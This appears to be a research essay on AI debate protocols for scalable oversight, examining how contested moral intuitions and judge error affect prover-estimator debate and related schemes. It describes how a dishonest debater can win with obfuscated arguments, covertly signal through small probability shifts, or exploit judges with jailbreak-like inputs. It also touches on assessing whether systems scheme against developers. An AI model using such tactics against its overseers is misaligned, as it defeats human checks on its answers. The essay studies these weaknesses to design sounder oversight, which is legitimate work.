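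At a leaf, the debaters in the 2023 paper's protocol can dispute how likely a person is to say yes, rather than which answer is right. In the paper's example, an AI system reviews studies of caffeine and learning and has to exclude any with a clear methodological flaw. Alice says that a person would find such a flaw in a particular study with probability ¾. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to ¾. If Bob doesn't object, the protocol draws a yes or no at random, with a ¾ chance of yes, and the computation continues from that answer.

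This lets a debater describe a contested claim honestly, for example by saying "52% of judges would call this wrong". However, the theorem requires two conditions. First, if the oracle's probabilities change by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K times that amount, where K is a constant. Second, the full computation must output yes either more than two thirds of the time or less than one third of the time. Even when K is 1, checking one disputed step takes about 20 million answers with the constants in the published protocol. The theorem shows that this number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but nobody could collect that many human answers for each debate.

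### What disagreement should do to a probability

The share of people who accept a claim is not the probability that it is true. To infer that probability from the share, a developer needs a view about what disagreement shows, and philosophers hold different views on this.

In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. It seems clear that both should become much less confident. Adam Elga generalises this into the equal weight view, on which you should give an epistemic peer's opinion the same weight as your own. An epistemic peer is someone as well informed and as good at judging the matter as you are. Views of this kind are called conciliationism. If a judge is 90% sure that operating is wrong and a peer is 90% sure that it is right, conciliationism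 implies that both should move to about 50%.

Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference ignores how well each person reasoned. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.2, and one person says 0.2 while the other says 0.8. Splitting the difference would make the first person abandon the right answer because someone else made a mistake. If both had reasoned badly and said 0.8 and 0.9, it would be strange if meeting at 0.85 made their opinion reasonable. Kelly accepts that a peer's disagreement is evidence, but thinks it must be weighed with the original evidence and may count for little.

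As Elga recognises, the restaurant case also differs from the surgeon case because the friends agree about arithmetic in general, which gives each good reason to trust the other. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, so Elga thinks they may not regard each other as peers. Alice and Bob are in this position, since each thinks the other is wrong about rights, consequences and dozens of cases. Christensen takes the stricter view that you should assess the other person's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute. By that standard, it is hard to see why a well-read utilitarian should count for less than a well-read critic.

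Kelly may be right about what individual judges should believe, but his view gives no number to a developer who can't tell which judge has reasoned well. Williamson's view of evidence has the same drawback.

Nor does a 70 to 30 split among 100 judges simply translate into a probability of 0.7. Suppose a developer starts out undecided, and each judge independently has a 60% chance of being right. Each vote then multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in favour of the answer it supports. The majority has 40 votes more, so the odds that it is right are

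1.5<sup>40</sup> to 1,

or about 11 million to one. If each judge has a 40% chance of being right, the odds are 11 million to one against the majority. At 50%, the vote reveals nothing. If everyone on a side is repeating a single shared reaction, there are really only two opinions to compare, and the odds are even. So the probability depends almost entirely on how reliable and how independent the judges are, and on cases like the surgeon's nobody has been able to measure their reliability. When opinion is closely divided, a developer has little basis for moving far from one half.

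### Obfuscated arguments

Debate theorists started using probabilities inside debates because of a different problem, obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build such an argument even when both debaters know its conclusion is wrong.

The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number so large that factoring it is impractical, although a quick test shows that it has factors. Alice claims that it has none, and supports this by claiming that there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these two claims is false, but Bob would have to find a factor to know which. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he picks in the same way. The judge ends up checking a small range and almost always finds that Alice is right about it.

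To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and asserts both A and "if A then F". Exactly one of the two is false. She can then split each of them in the same way, which gives four claims, still with only one false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong.

Barnes and Christiano think debaters could make such arguments for every physics question their team studied. An honest argument with 1,024 necessary steps may look the same to the judge, because in both cases one debater says every step is fine and the other says there is probably a mistake somewhere.

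The surgeon debate has almost the opposite difficulty. Both debaters know exactly which claim they disagree about, but nobody can settle it. In both situations, Bob's honest response is to state a probability, because he can't prove that any particular step is false.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) builds a protocol around that response. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

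1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob states how likely he thinks it is that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward that is larger, on average, the more closely Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
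4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the claim above. If it differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses, and if she said "about right", nothing changes hands. Bob always receives the opposite amount.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with Bob's estimate for it.
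6. In the last round, the judge's answer takes the place of Bob's new probabilities. If Bob said 0.7, Alice predicted "too low" and the judge says yes, she gains 0.3.

The stakes grow each round, so if Alice is honest and eventually catches Bob in an inconsistency, she gains more than she could have lost in earlier rounds.

Suppose Alice offers eight subclaims, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob gives each a 7/8 probability of being true and adds that one is certainly false, which is consistent with his view that her conclusion is false. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and says his estimate is too low, she gains 1/8 seven times out of eight and loses 7/8 the other time. Her average gain is zero, so the obfuscated argument gives her no advantage.

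Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average over questions, Bob can always hold a dishonest Alice close to this result with computing power not too far above hers. The computing power he needs rises steeply with the number of subclaims, by a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup> for q of them, or about a billion for ten. An honest Alice can do well only if she can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable argument.

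Stability limits how much errors can grow as they move up the tree. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if, whatever ε is and however the errors are related, its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If a claim counts as true when most published studies support it, and two thirds of them do, ρ is 4. If an argument needs all q of its premises, ρ is q, because a single error is enough to overturn it.

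The earlier *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes the intended kind of argument as one where, if Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability, he should believe the conclusion with, say, 95%. With the five premises at 0.8, by contrast, each additional premise lowers the probability of the conclusion. Barnes pointed out in a comment that the definition of stability then in use excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate. That definition also contained a mistake, which three new co-authors found and corrected. Under the corrected definition, an argument that needs all its premises can still count as stable, but with ρ as large as q, the protocol has no real advantage over expanding the full tree.

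If Alice's only argument for a true answer is unstable, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one.

### A tree that depends on one contested leaf

Alice's argument against act utilitarianism has three premises. Suppose claim 1, about what the theory implies, and claim 3, the logical one, each have a probability of 0.99. Claim 2 has probability p, which the developer takes to be the share of judges who say that operating is wrong. If the three claims are independent, the conclusion has a probability of 0.99 × 0.99 × p, or about 0.98p. Suppose the developer accepts the conclusion if its probability is above one half.

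| Probability of claim 2 | Probability that all three premises are true | Does the developer accept the argument? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.88 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 0.52 | 0.51 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | No |

A shift of two points reverses the answer to the main question when judges are evenly divided, but makes no difference when nine in ten agree. With evenly divided judges, the argument therefore isn't stable in the ordinary sense, which requires that small changes in the probabilities of the leaf claims don't change the answer. In the detective debates, biased rhetoric moved verdicts by 8.6 points, more than four times the shift needed here. Even without such influence, it would take up to 15,000 answers to establish that a true share of 0.52 is above the threshold of 0.51.

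This argument can meet the formal condition. It has three premises, so its ρ is 3, lower than for most studies. If the judge's answers are wrong at most 1% of the time, the conclusion is wrong at most 3% of the time. But if the answer to claim 2 is as likely to be wrong as right, the limit is 3 × 0.5, or 150%, which guarantees nothing. The formal condition limits how errors spread from the leaves, but it doesn't make the judge's answer to a leaf like claim 2 more reliable.

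The theorem about stochastic oracles excludes this case. It applies only if the computation outputs yes more than two thirds or less than one third of the time, and 0.98p falls between those limits when between 34% and 68% of judges say that operating is wrong. In that range, the theorem gives no guarantee about which side will win.

Prover-estimator debate would not train the debaters towards either answer. If a randomly chosen judge is as likely to say yes as no, Bob can give claim 2 a probability of 0.5, and Alice can't gain by calling this too high or too low. Bob's estimate for the main claim would be about 0.49, so Alice would get nearly the same reward whether she said act utilitarianism is true or false. If one particular judge decides every debate, training would instead teach the debaters her opinion about surgeons, because they can do better by learning it.

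### Newer protocols

The October 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues replaces Bob's estimates with a simpler task. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob first works out how sensitive her argument is to errors, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

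Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, when a majority don't. She must have misreported at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one of those. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single error could overturn the majority, and she loses for making too delicate an argument. If Bob's chance of picking a false claim is at least 1/ρ at each level, he catches a false answer over d levels with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, he catches it in at least one debate in 64, whereas the full tree for 99 papers at each level would have nearly a million leaves.

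Li and colleagues prove that this works for each question, not just on average, and that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same tree if it treats the judge as a black box, using no information about how she arrives at her answers.

Neither result helps with the surgeon case. The judge in this model is a fixed function that always gives the same yes or no to the same question, so the model doesn't include disagreement among judges. Alice's argument passes if the limit is 3 or more. Bob then sends each of her three premises to the next round with equal probability, and whenever claim 2 reaches the judge, the judge's answer is correct by definition. The protocol penalises an argument for depending on too many delicate steps, but does nothing about an argument that depends on one step about which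 people disagree.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) does without the second debater. One of its methods works if the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same when a small fraction of the judge's answers are wrong. An argument with one decisive intuition isn't robust, since a single wrong answer changes the result.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, return to the stochastic oracle and ask what else a debater can do while still winning. In their example, a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe selects evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. They prove that Alice can shift each of her stated probabilities by an amount too small for Bob to challenge successfully, and that over many rounds these shifts can reveal a good deal about another matter. The shifts change her chance of winning by at most about one percentage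 point. To limit such signalling, they let Bob challenge a persistent drift across many rounds. Under this rule, an honest debater still wins at least 60% of the time when her claim is correct, while one who shifts her probabilities by more than a certain amount wins less than 1% of the time.

This work also treats the oracle's answers as the standard of accuracy, so it gives no method for handling disagreement between people. But it suggests another risk, because a change of one percentage point that is harmless when the main claim has a probability of 0.9 could matter when the probability is 0.505.

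### Several intuitions with one source

Alice might offer more cases to avoid relying on one contested leaf. Besides the surgeon, she could use the footbridge, a sheriff who frames an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot, explorers who blow up a man stuck in the mouth of a flooding cave, and a captain who throws a passenger out of an overloaded lifeboat. In each case, someone kills one person to save several. If even one of these killings maximises well-being but is still wrong, act utilitarianism is false.

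Suppose each verdict has a probability of only 0.5. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is true is

1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.97.

If the five verdicts were independent, they would refute the theory almost conclusively, even though each has only a 0.5 probability of being true. But they may all come from one psychological source, such as a strong aversion to killing someone who threatens nobody. All five are then true if that aversion is a good guide to what is wrong in such cases, and all five are false if it is a habit suited to ordinary life that misleads people here. The probability that at least one is true stays at 0.5, however many cases of the same kind are added.

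Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine evidence of this kind. They discuss safety assessments for advanced AI, and imagine ten papers that each suggest a system isn't scheming against its developers. Together they look reassuring, but if all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, the risk is much higher than it seems. Debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, but in these assessments each part yields a probability, and the probabilities depend on each other in complicated ways.

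They also expect that some subtasks will remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree. They think dividing the question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. The surgeon case probably meets that condition, since people find it easier to say whether he may operate than whether act utilitarianism is true. Their point about correlation is more serious for Alice's five cases.

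The stochastic oracle makes the problem worse because it treats all answers as independent. Suppose the same half of the population condemns all five killings and the other half condemns none. Half of the people then think that Alice has refuted act utilitarianism, and half think that she hasn't. But the protocol takes each answer from a different person, so 97% of the time at least one of them would condemn the killing they were asked about, and the protocol would declare the theory false.

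Assuming independence can also make an argument that needs all its premises look too weak. The figure of 0.33 for five premises at 0.8 was correct only because the premises were independent. If they are all true or all false together, the probability that all five are true is 0.8. If no two can be false together, that probability is zero, because the five 20% chances of error add up to 100% and one premise is always false. The judge's verdicts on the individual premises are compatible with any probability from zero to 0.8.

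An undated forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, works out how little extra evidence can be worth when its errors are correlated. By a standard formula, n pieces of evidence whose errors have a correlation of c with each other are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. However large n becomes, this never exceeds 1/c. With a correlation of 0.01 the limit is 100, and with a correlation of 0.25 it is only 4. Checking the pieces one at a time doesn't reveal the correlation, because each has the same error rate as it would if they were independent. The post's target is a construction in the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate, which made arguments stable by taking a majority vote over independent evidence. The corrected definition of stability allows for any pattern of errors, but the price is that it no longer promises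 that more evidence will make the conclusion more certain.

Prover-estimator debate lets Bob represent a common source, because he assigns probabilities to combinations of subclaims and can say that Alice's five verdicts are either all true or all false. Barnes and Christiano's version achieves something similar by asking for the probability of each answer given the earlier ones. But the judge sees only one leaf. If Bob says that the verdicts share a source and Alice says that they are independent, both will give each verdict a probability of 0.5, and the judge's answer about a single case can't show who is right. This matters less with factual subclaims, because estimates that are all close to 0 or 1 leave little room for disagreement about how the subclaims are related.

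A developer could instead ask each judge about all five cases. If the same people condemned every killing, that would be good evidence of a common source for the verdicts, and the developer could stop counting them as five separate reasons. The pattern would not show whether that source is a sound moral sense or a shared mistake, so the probability that the verdicts as a group are right would still be about one half.

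## Letting the protocol decline to rule

When a leaf claim is about as likely to be false as true, and asking more judges doesn't help, a developer may prefer no verdict to an arbitrary one. A protocol could exclude such claims by subject, or let a debater cancel verdicts that might be mistaken. It could also state what follows from each possible verdict and leave the choice to the user.

### Leaving out value judgements

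The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues describes an AI system that does research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. It restricts the system to conceptual or empirical questions about AI research that do not involve "(some notion of) value judgements". One sample question is which rule a program should use for storing context while it operates a computer. Developers log and monitor conversations with the system, partly to check that the questions stay within scope.

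This would keep out the surgeon debate, because "Is act utilitarianism false?" is clearly a question about ethics. But an argument that starts with a technical question can end at a value judgement. The sample question is which storage rule is "appropriate", and the answer may depend on how much speed is worth giving up to protect users' privacy. Buhl and colleagues would also hold debates on whether a step is "the right next action" in a research project. Bob could object that the step puts confidential data at risk, and the leaf claim might then be about how much that risk matters. So a developer would have to screen the leaf claims as well as the main questions.

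The protocol then needs a rule for what happens when a debate reaches an excluded claim. If the debate ends without a winner, whoever is losing will try to reach such a claim, which is easy because almost any recommendation raises the question of whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. If the debater who challenges a value judgement loses, Alice can put false ones into her argument and Bob can't challenge them without losing. The safest rule is that Alice loses if her argument depends on a disputed value judgement, but then she could defend almost no recommendation that involves a trade-off.

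Some value judgements are also uncontested. Hardly anyone disputes that it is wrong to torture people for fun. Philosophers who take a side on whether you would survive the teletransporter split almost evenly, though that isn't obviously a question about values. The sketch's reason for the restriction is that people are probably less systematically biased on the remaining questions, which suggests sorting claims by how judges respond to them instead of by subject. For example, a developer could put each leaf claim to a sample of judges and exclude it if fewer than 80% agree.

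That test would catch the teletransporter case, but it would let through any mistake that nearly everyone makes. It would also let through all three premises of the mere addition paradox if most people find each of them convincing. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, lists "moral blind spots" among the sources of systematic human error, and people with a blind spot may not notice that a question is a moral one. A plantation owner in 1800 might have seen how to get more work out of enslaved people as a purely technical question.

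### Letting a debater overwrite verdicts

The rule that Irving proposed in 2025 doesn't require anyone to sort questions by subject. It assumes that the judge is wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, without assuming that anybody knows which ones. The fraction is measured against a distribution μ, which says how often each question comes up. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it isn't. Bob chooses a function R that marks every possible question with a 0 or a 1, under two rules:

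1. If the debate puts a question x to the judge and R(x) = 1, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.
2. Bob may mark only a small share of questions: Pr<sub>x∼μ</sub>(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε.

This protects against the judge's mistakes. Suppose Alice's statement is false and the full tree would show this if the judge made no errors. The judge gets at most a fraction ε of the questions wrong, so Bob can mark exactly those questions and put in the right answers. The debate then runs as if the judge were infallible, and Alice loses. This differs from the usual formal analyses of debate, which, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, treat human judgements as defining what is correct.

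However, Bob can also overwrite correct answers to defeat a true statement. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins if and only if she has an argument that survives whichever ε-fraction of answers Bob changes.

The eight-card example shows which arguments can survive. Suppose each card has a number from 1 to 9, questions are equally likely to be about any card, and ε is one eighth, so Bob may overwrite one card. If Alice truthfully says that the total is 44, he changes any card and wins. If she says that the total is more than 30, the most he can do is lower it to 36 by turning the 9 into a 1, so Alice wins.

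Since Alice can lose while defending a true statement, her defeat doesn't show that the statement is false. To find out more, a developer can hold a second debate in which she defends the opposite:

| Claim | Does Alice win defending it? | Does she win defending the opposite? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total is more than 30 | Yes | No | The claim stands |
| The total is less than 30 | No | Yes | The opposite stands |
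| The total is exactly 44 | No | No | No ruling |

In an earlier comment, Irving had similarly described the aim as a protocol that detects when such errors could reverse the answer and then reports uncertainty. Buhl and colleagues accept a comparable drawback for unstable arguments, but add that prover-estimator debate isn't very useful if such arguments are common.

### The snapshot called Cliff

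Bob can't write R down. Even if every question were only 100 bits long, he would have to mark 2<sup>100</sup> of them. Irving's solution adapts cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent:

1. The debate starts with the main question.
2. The protocol saves a copy of Bob at that point, called Cliff. Anyone who wants to know whether R marks a question asks Cliff, who returns to his saved state after each answer, so he can't adapt to earlier questions.
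3. The protocol draws questions at random from μ and checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate as usual, except that Bob sets the answer to any question Cliff rejects.

The check in step 3 needs only a small sample. If Cliff would reject 1% of questions, the chance that he rejects none in a random sample of 300 is about 5%. But Cliff has to decide what to reject before the debate has shown which questions matter, and Irving thinks this could be very hard. Irving suggests building Cliff up gradually as the debate moves down the tree. He hasn't worked out how, because the judge can get overlapping questions from different branches.

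### Rare subjects

Suppose ε is 1%, and population ethics makes up 0.1% of the questions people ordinarily face. Bob can mark every question in the subject and still have 90% of his allowance left. If Alice argues that world Z is better than world A, he overwrites the verdict on benign addition. If she argues that it isn't, he overwrites the direct comparison. She loses both debates, so the protocol gives no ruling.

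That is a sensible result for a judge whose intuitions contradict each other. But Bob can do the same to any claim in population ethics, including the claim that a world of a million happy people is better than one in which the same million are in torment. The rule separates rare questions from common ones, not contested questions from obvious ones. (The 300 questions that test Cliff would probably not reveal what he is doing either. There is a 74% chance that none of them is about population ethics.)

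A developer could choose a smaller ε, but would then have to assume that the judge is more accurate:

| ε | Largest share of ordinary questions the judge may get wrong | Share of population ethics Bob can overwrite |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 | All of it |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | All of it |
| 0.05% | 1 in 2,000 | Half |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | A tenth |

Even a tenth is far more than Bob needs, because one debate depends on only a few claims. If Alice's argument needs a particular claim x, Bob can defeat the argument whenever μ(x) ≤ ε by marking x alone. People rarely have to decide whether a surgeon may kill a patient when nobody will find out, so Bob could almost certainly overwrite claim 2 at any ε in the table.

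Alice can protect herself by offering so many separate arguments that Bob would exceed his allowance if he overwrote a claim in each. If each argument needs its own claim that comes up once in a million questions, and ε is 0.01%, she needs more than 100 arguments. She could reach that number with 101 variations on the surgeon case, all of which may depend on a single reaction. The rule is safe against this only if ε is an upper limit on the judge's errors.

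Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion in a comment on Irving's post. He imagined replacing the judge with a halting oracle, an idealised device that always correctly determines whether a computer program will eventually stop. In a debate about one program, T, the answers relevant to T are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob can overwrite all the relevant ones. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

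Dai asked whether Bob gets to choose R after seeing the main question. Irving's reply didn't answer this, but his list of steps puts the question before the snapshot, so Bob apparently does. Developers could instead save one copy of Bob in advance and use it in every debate. Bob would then have to spread his allowance over all subjects, and obvious claims in rare subjects would have a better chance. The reasoning that false statements lose would still hold, because the judge's errors are the same in every debate. However, Cliff would have to know all those errors in advance, on every subject.

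### Choosing ε without an answer key

Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε without known answers to compare with the judge's. Irving first replied that teams with more time and expertise could partly check the judge. This check works only if developers also know μ, which he admits is hard to find out.

His other reply was that developers could choose a task, such as AI safety research, raise ε until the system stops making progress on it, and then lower ε a little. Irving says this "isn't amazing". This procedure finds the largest margin for error that the task allows, which may be smaller than the judge's actual error rate. It also requires a way to recognise progress. In AI research, developers can see whether a method works, but no comparable test exists for ethics. Because a larger ε affects rare subjects first, a developer who watched only the research task could make the protocol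 useless for population ethics without noticing.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single error rate was too crude. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being flattered, and some of these mistakes are predictable rather than random. A more detailed theory of error might let Bob overwrite more verdicts where judges are known to be unreliable and fewer elsewhere. Developers could probably build such a theory for arithmetic or medicine. For cases like the surgeon's, they could measure how fatigue and flattery affect the verdicts, but not how often a rested and unflattered judge is right.

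Later protocols haven't solved this problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future work and cite Irving's post. The October 2026 protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* covers the same class of stable problems as prover-estimator debate, and improving on it would require further assumptions about human judgements. In a separate comment, Irving divides the safety of debate into two questions: whether every slightly altered version of the full computation is safe, and whether debate training produces one of those versions. He says that if people are systematically biased, the answer to the first question can be no before debate training matters.

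### Answers that begin with "if"

A protocol could also report how the answer to the main question depends on the contested claim. It would work out the answer once with "yes" in place of the judge's verdict and once with "no". For the surgeon tree, the result is:

- If it is wrong for the surgeon to operate, act utilitarianism is false.
- If it isn't wrong, this argument gives no reason to reject act utilitarianism.

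The second statement is weaker than the first, because a theory can survive one counterexample and still be false. But the debaters can dispute both statements in the normal way. Both statements depend on claims 1 and 3, which are about facts and logic, so a developer can reward the debaters for getting those claims right without rewarding any opinion about surgeons.

With k contested claims, there are up to 2<sup>k</sup> combinations to consider, or 1,024 for ten claims, although many may lead to the same answer. Some are contradictory, and so impossible. The mere addition paradox involves four claims and therefore 16 combinations, and the only contradictory one is to accept all three premises and deny that Z is better. A judge who finds the premises and the denial all obvious holds that combination, so none of the other 15 would match what she believes. The list would at least show her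 that she has to change her mind about something.

The value of a conditional answer depends on what the user has to decide. Suppose a hospital board asks whether its surgeons may ever kill one patient to save five. If the surgeon in the story acts wrongly, the board should say no. If he acts rightly, it should almost certainly still say no, because a real hospital couldn't keep the killings secret and people would stop coming for check-ups. The answer is the same either way, so the protocol can give the board a plain "no" and leave the contested claim undecided. The practical question is easier than the theoretical one because it includes the side effects Bob raised, which Alice had to remove from her imaginary case.

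Other decisions do depend on the contested claim. A charitable foundation might have to choose between improving the lives of existing people and funding a programme that leads to many additional people with modestly good lives. A protocol could answer that the foundation should choose the second programme if adding such people makes the world better, and the first if it doesn't. That is enough if the foundation already has a settled view on that question. Otherwise, it learns which question matters and that the rest of the argument is sound, but not which programme to choose. The foundation can't decline to rule as the protocol did, because if it does nothing, neither programme gets the money.

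It may be able to manage with a rough probability. Suppose the second programme is 10 units better than the first if the contested claim is true and 2 units worse if it is false. With probability p that the claim is true, the second programme is better on average when

10p − 2(1 − p) > 0,

which means when p is above one sixth. The foundation then doesn't need to know whether p is 0.4 or 0.6. But this assumes that a unit of value means the same on both moral views, and philosophers have no agreed way to compare them.

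Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, favour a parliamentary approach to aligning AI systems. In a moral parliament, as philosophers usually describe it, each moral view has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and the delegates bargain and vote. This may avoid the need for a common unit, but someone still has to allocate the seats. If half of the judges accept benign addition and half reject it, whoever allocates the seats must still turn that split into a probability to decide how many delegates each side should get.

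A losing debater can also exploit conditional answers. If Alice is about to lose over a plain fact, she can call it contested and ask for an answer that begins with "if". The protocol would need to check such requests, for instance by testing whether a sample of judges disagrees.

### Dai and Irving on philosophy under pressure

In 2025, Dai and Irving discussed the broader problem in the comments on an online version of the safety case. Dai worried about the assumption of good human input. Debate could raise kinds of questions that judges had never considered, and he thinks people generally handle such questions by doing philosophy, which is slow. A judge without enough time may answer in confusion, or a debater may find an unusual input that works on her much as a jailbreak works on a language model. The safety case relies on continued training during deployment to handle changes in the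 questions, but Dai pointed out that problems could start earlier, while the debaters are still learning.

Irving broadly agreed, and suggested formalising part of the subject. Developers would check a formal theory against people's answers to familiar questions, then use the theory to rely less on people's answers to unfamiliar ones. Dai replied that nobody can quickly become confident that a formal theory in philosophy is right. He gave decision theory and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical account of ideal prediction, as examples of theories that had looked good until people examined them more deeply. Irving regards both as successes like Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works over a large range.

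Dai then argued that human philosophy is path dependent, since people are prone to accept mistaken ideas and are hard to talk out of them later. He cited the split of Western philosophy into analytic and continental traditions, and the confident disagreements among analytic philosophers. He hopes that people left to themselves still make progress, but says the process "probably can't withstand much external optimization pressure". Debate training could apply such pressure, since it rewards debaters for whatever convinces the judge.

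The claim of path dependence is well supported. List's theorem shows how the order of claims can decide what someone ends up believing, and Rawls accepted that the course of a person's reflection can affect where it ends. Dai's evidence for fragility is weaker. The split between traditions shows that philosophers can disagree widely for a long time, but not how much pressure it would take to mislead either one. The detective experiment found that rhetoric affects people's verdicts, but it tested them after they had read only a single debate.

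Irving's answer was to work within the known limits of imperfect theories. Suppose people have theory A, which fails in extreme conditions, and AI systems have discovered a better theory B that they can't convey to people even through debate. People may still know the range over which they have tested A. A debater can then say that a question has no reliable answer because answering it would require using A outside that range. Irving thinks debate can establish this more easily than it can establish B. He notes that physicists found signs of the limits of Newtonian physics long before they had relativity or quantum mechanics.

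In the surgeon debate, theory A would be our ordinary moral intuitions. Bob could say that nobody has tested them on killings that are certain to stay secret, and the judge could accept this without knowing whether operating is wrong. This is a good argument for declining to rule. But the comparison with physics makes ethics look more rigorous than it is. Physicists checked Newton's predictions against measurements, whereas people have mostly checked their everyday moral judgements against other people's judgements. Physicists can also express the limits of a theory as speeds and lengths, while Alice and Bob could argue for a long time about whether a case is too strange for us to trust our intuitions about it.

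Dai had objected that we can't say exactly where our philosophical theories are right. He asked what would happen if an AI system answered every physics question with Newtonian physics while adversaries could exploit its errors. Irving accepts that his approach limits what people can do, because the AI systems would know theory B but people couldn't use it. He says this is tolerable only if the world doesn't require perfect answers, which it might if several AI systems were competing and theory B gave one of them a decisive edge. He thinks there is a chance that we aren't in that situation, but neither he nor Dai offered evidence about how likely that is.

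So Irving's reply works for anyone who can wait, but it is little help to the foundation, which has to act on a question outside the tested range. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, a questioner described Dai's preferred plan as pausing AI development and enhancing human intelligence. A pause would give people more time before they had to act on such questions.

A third participant in the safety case discussion disagreed "quite strongly" with the idea that debate will be hard because philosophy is hard. He distinguished questions whose true answer takes a lot of work to find from questions that have no true answer, where people have to deliberate about what they want. He thought the first kind would cause trouble in technical subjects sooner than in philosophy, so researchers should look for solutions that work for any subject. He put ethics and decision theory in the second group.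 He shared the worry that choosing the wrong kind of moral deliberation could waste most of the value of the future, but called this problem "totally orthogonal" to making debate work in the technical sense.

He is right about the mathematics, since debate can reproduce the full tree's answer even if the judge's intuitions are bad. But many philosophers would reject his view of ethics, and a developer can't tell from the judge's verdicts who is right.

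The two problems also stay separate only as long as nobody uses debate to deliberate about values. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* considers whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to that case, but we might still want to extend them in our own way, even without a clear idea of what that is. If a developer put the question to a debate, the debaters would do much of the extending themselves, because they would choose the comparisons, the order and the wording. The third participant's position depends on keeping value judgements out of both the main question and the leaves of a debate.

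## Scoring the argument instead of the intuition

A protocol could ask the judge how good Alice's objection is, given the position it attacks, instead of declining to rule on claim 2. The judge would then not have to say whether it is wrong for the surgeon to operate. People often make judgements of this kind. A teacher, for example, can give a top mark to an essay that defends a view she thinks is mistaken.

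*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt to measure how well language models do this. Developers train models mainly on tasks with reliable feedback, so models tend to be worse at questions whose answers nobody can verify, including many about how to reduce risks from AI. On such questions people have to rely heavily on argument, which the team calls conceptual reasoning. The main idea, given in the team's earlier note *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, is that in subjects like philosophy it is easier to evaluate an argument in its context than a bottom-line conclusion. If so, people could give models useful feedback on philosophical questions without an answer key.

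### The dataset and the rubric

The Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset consists of positions, which range from one line to many pages, and critiques that try to refute them. The version posted in July 2026 has 951 critiques of 442 positions, on subjects from decision theory to politics, and a total of 1,458 ratings from six people. By August, the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Rating a critique takes at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour, whereas Barnes and Christiano's judges had ten minutes for a whole debate.

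Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven items:

| Item | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique's own statements is true, with more weight on the important ones |
| Clarity | How precisely a reader can tell what the critique is arguing |
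| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Suppose a position says that X and Y each have a 50% chance of being true, independently of each other, and that Z follows from either. Z has a 75% chance. A critique that attacks X could at most lower Z to 50%, a fall of one third, so its centrality is about 1/3. If the critique halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5. Multiplying the two gives 1/6, the extent to which the critique refutes the whole position. Raters start the overall score from this product, then adjust it for things like insight and errors.

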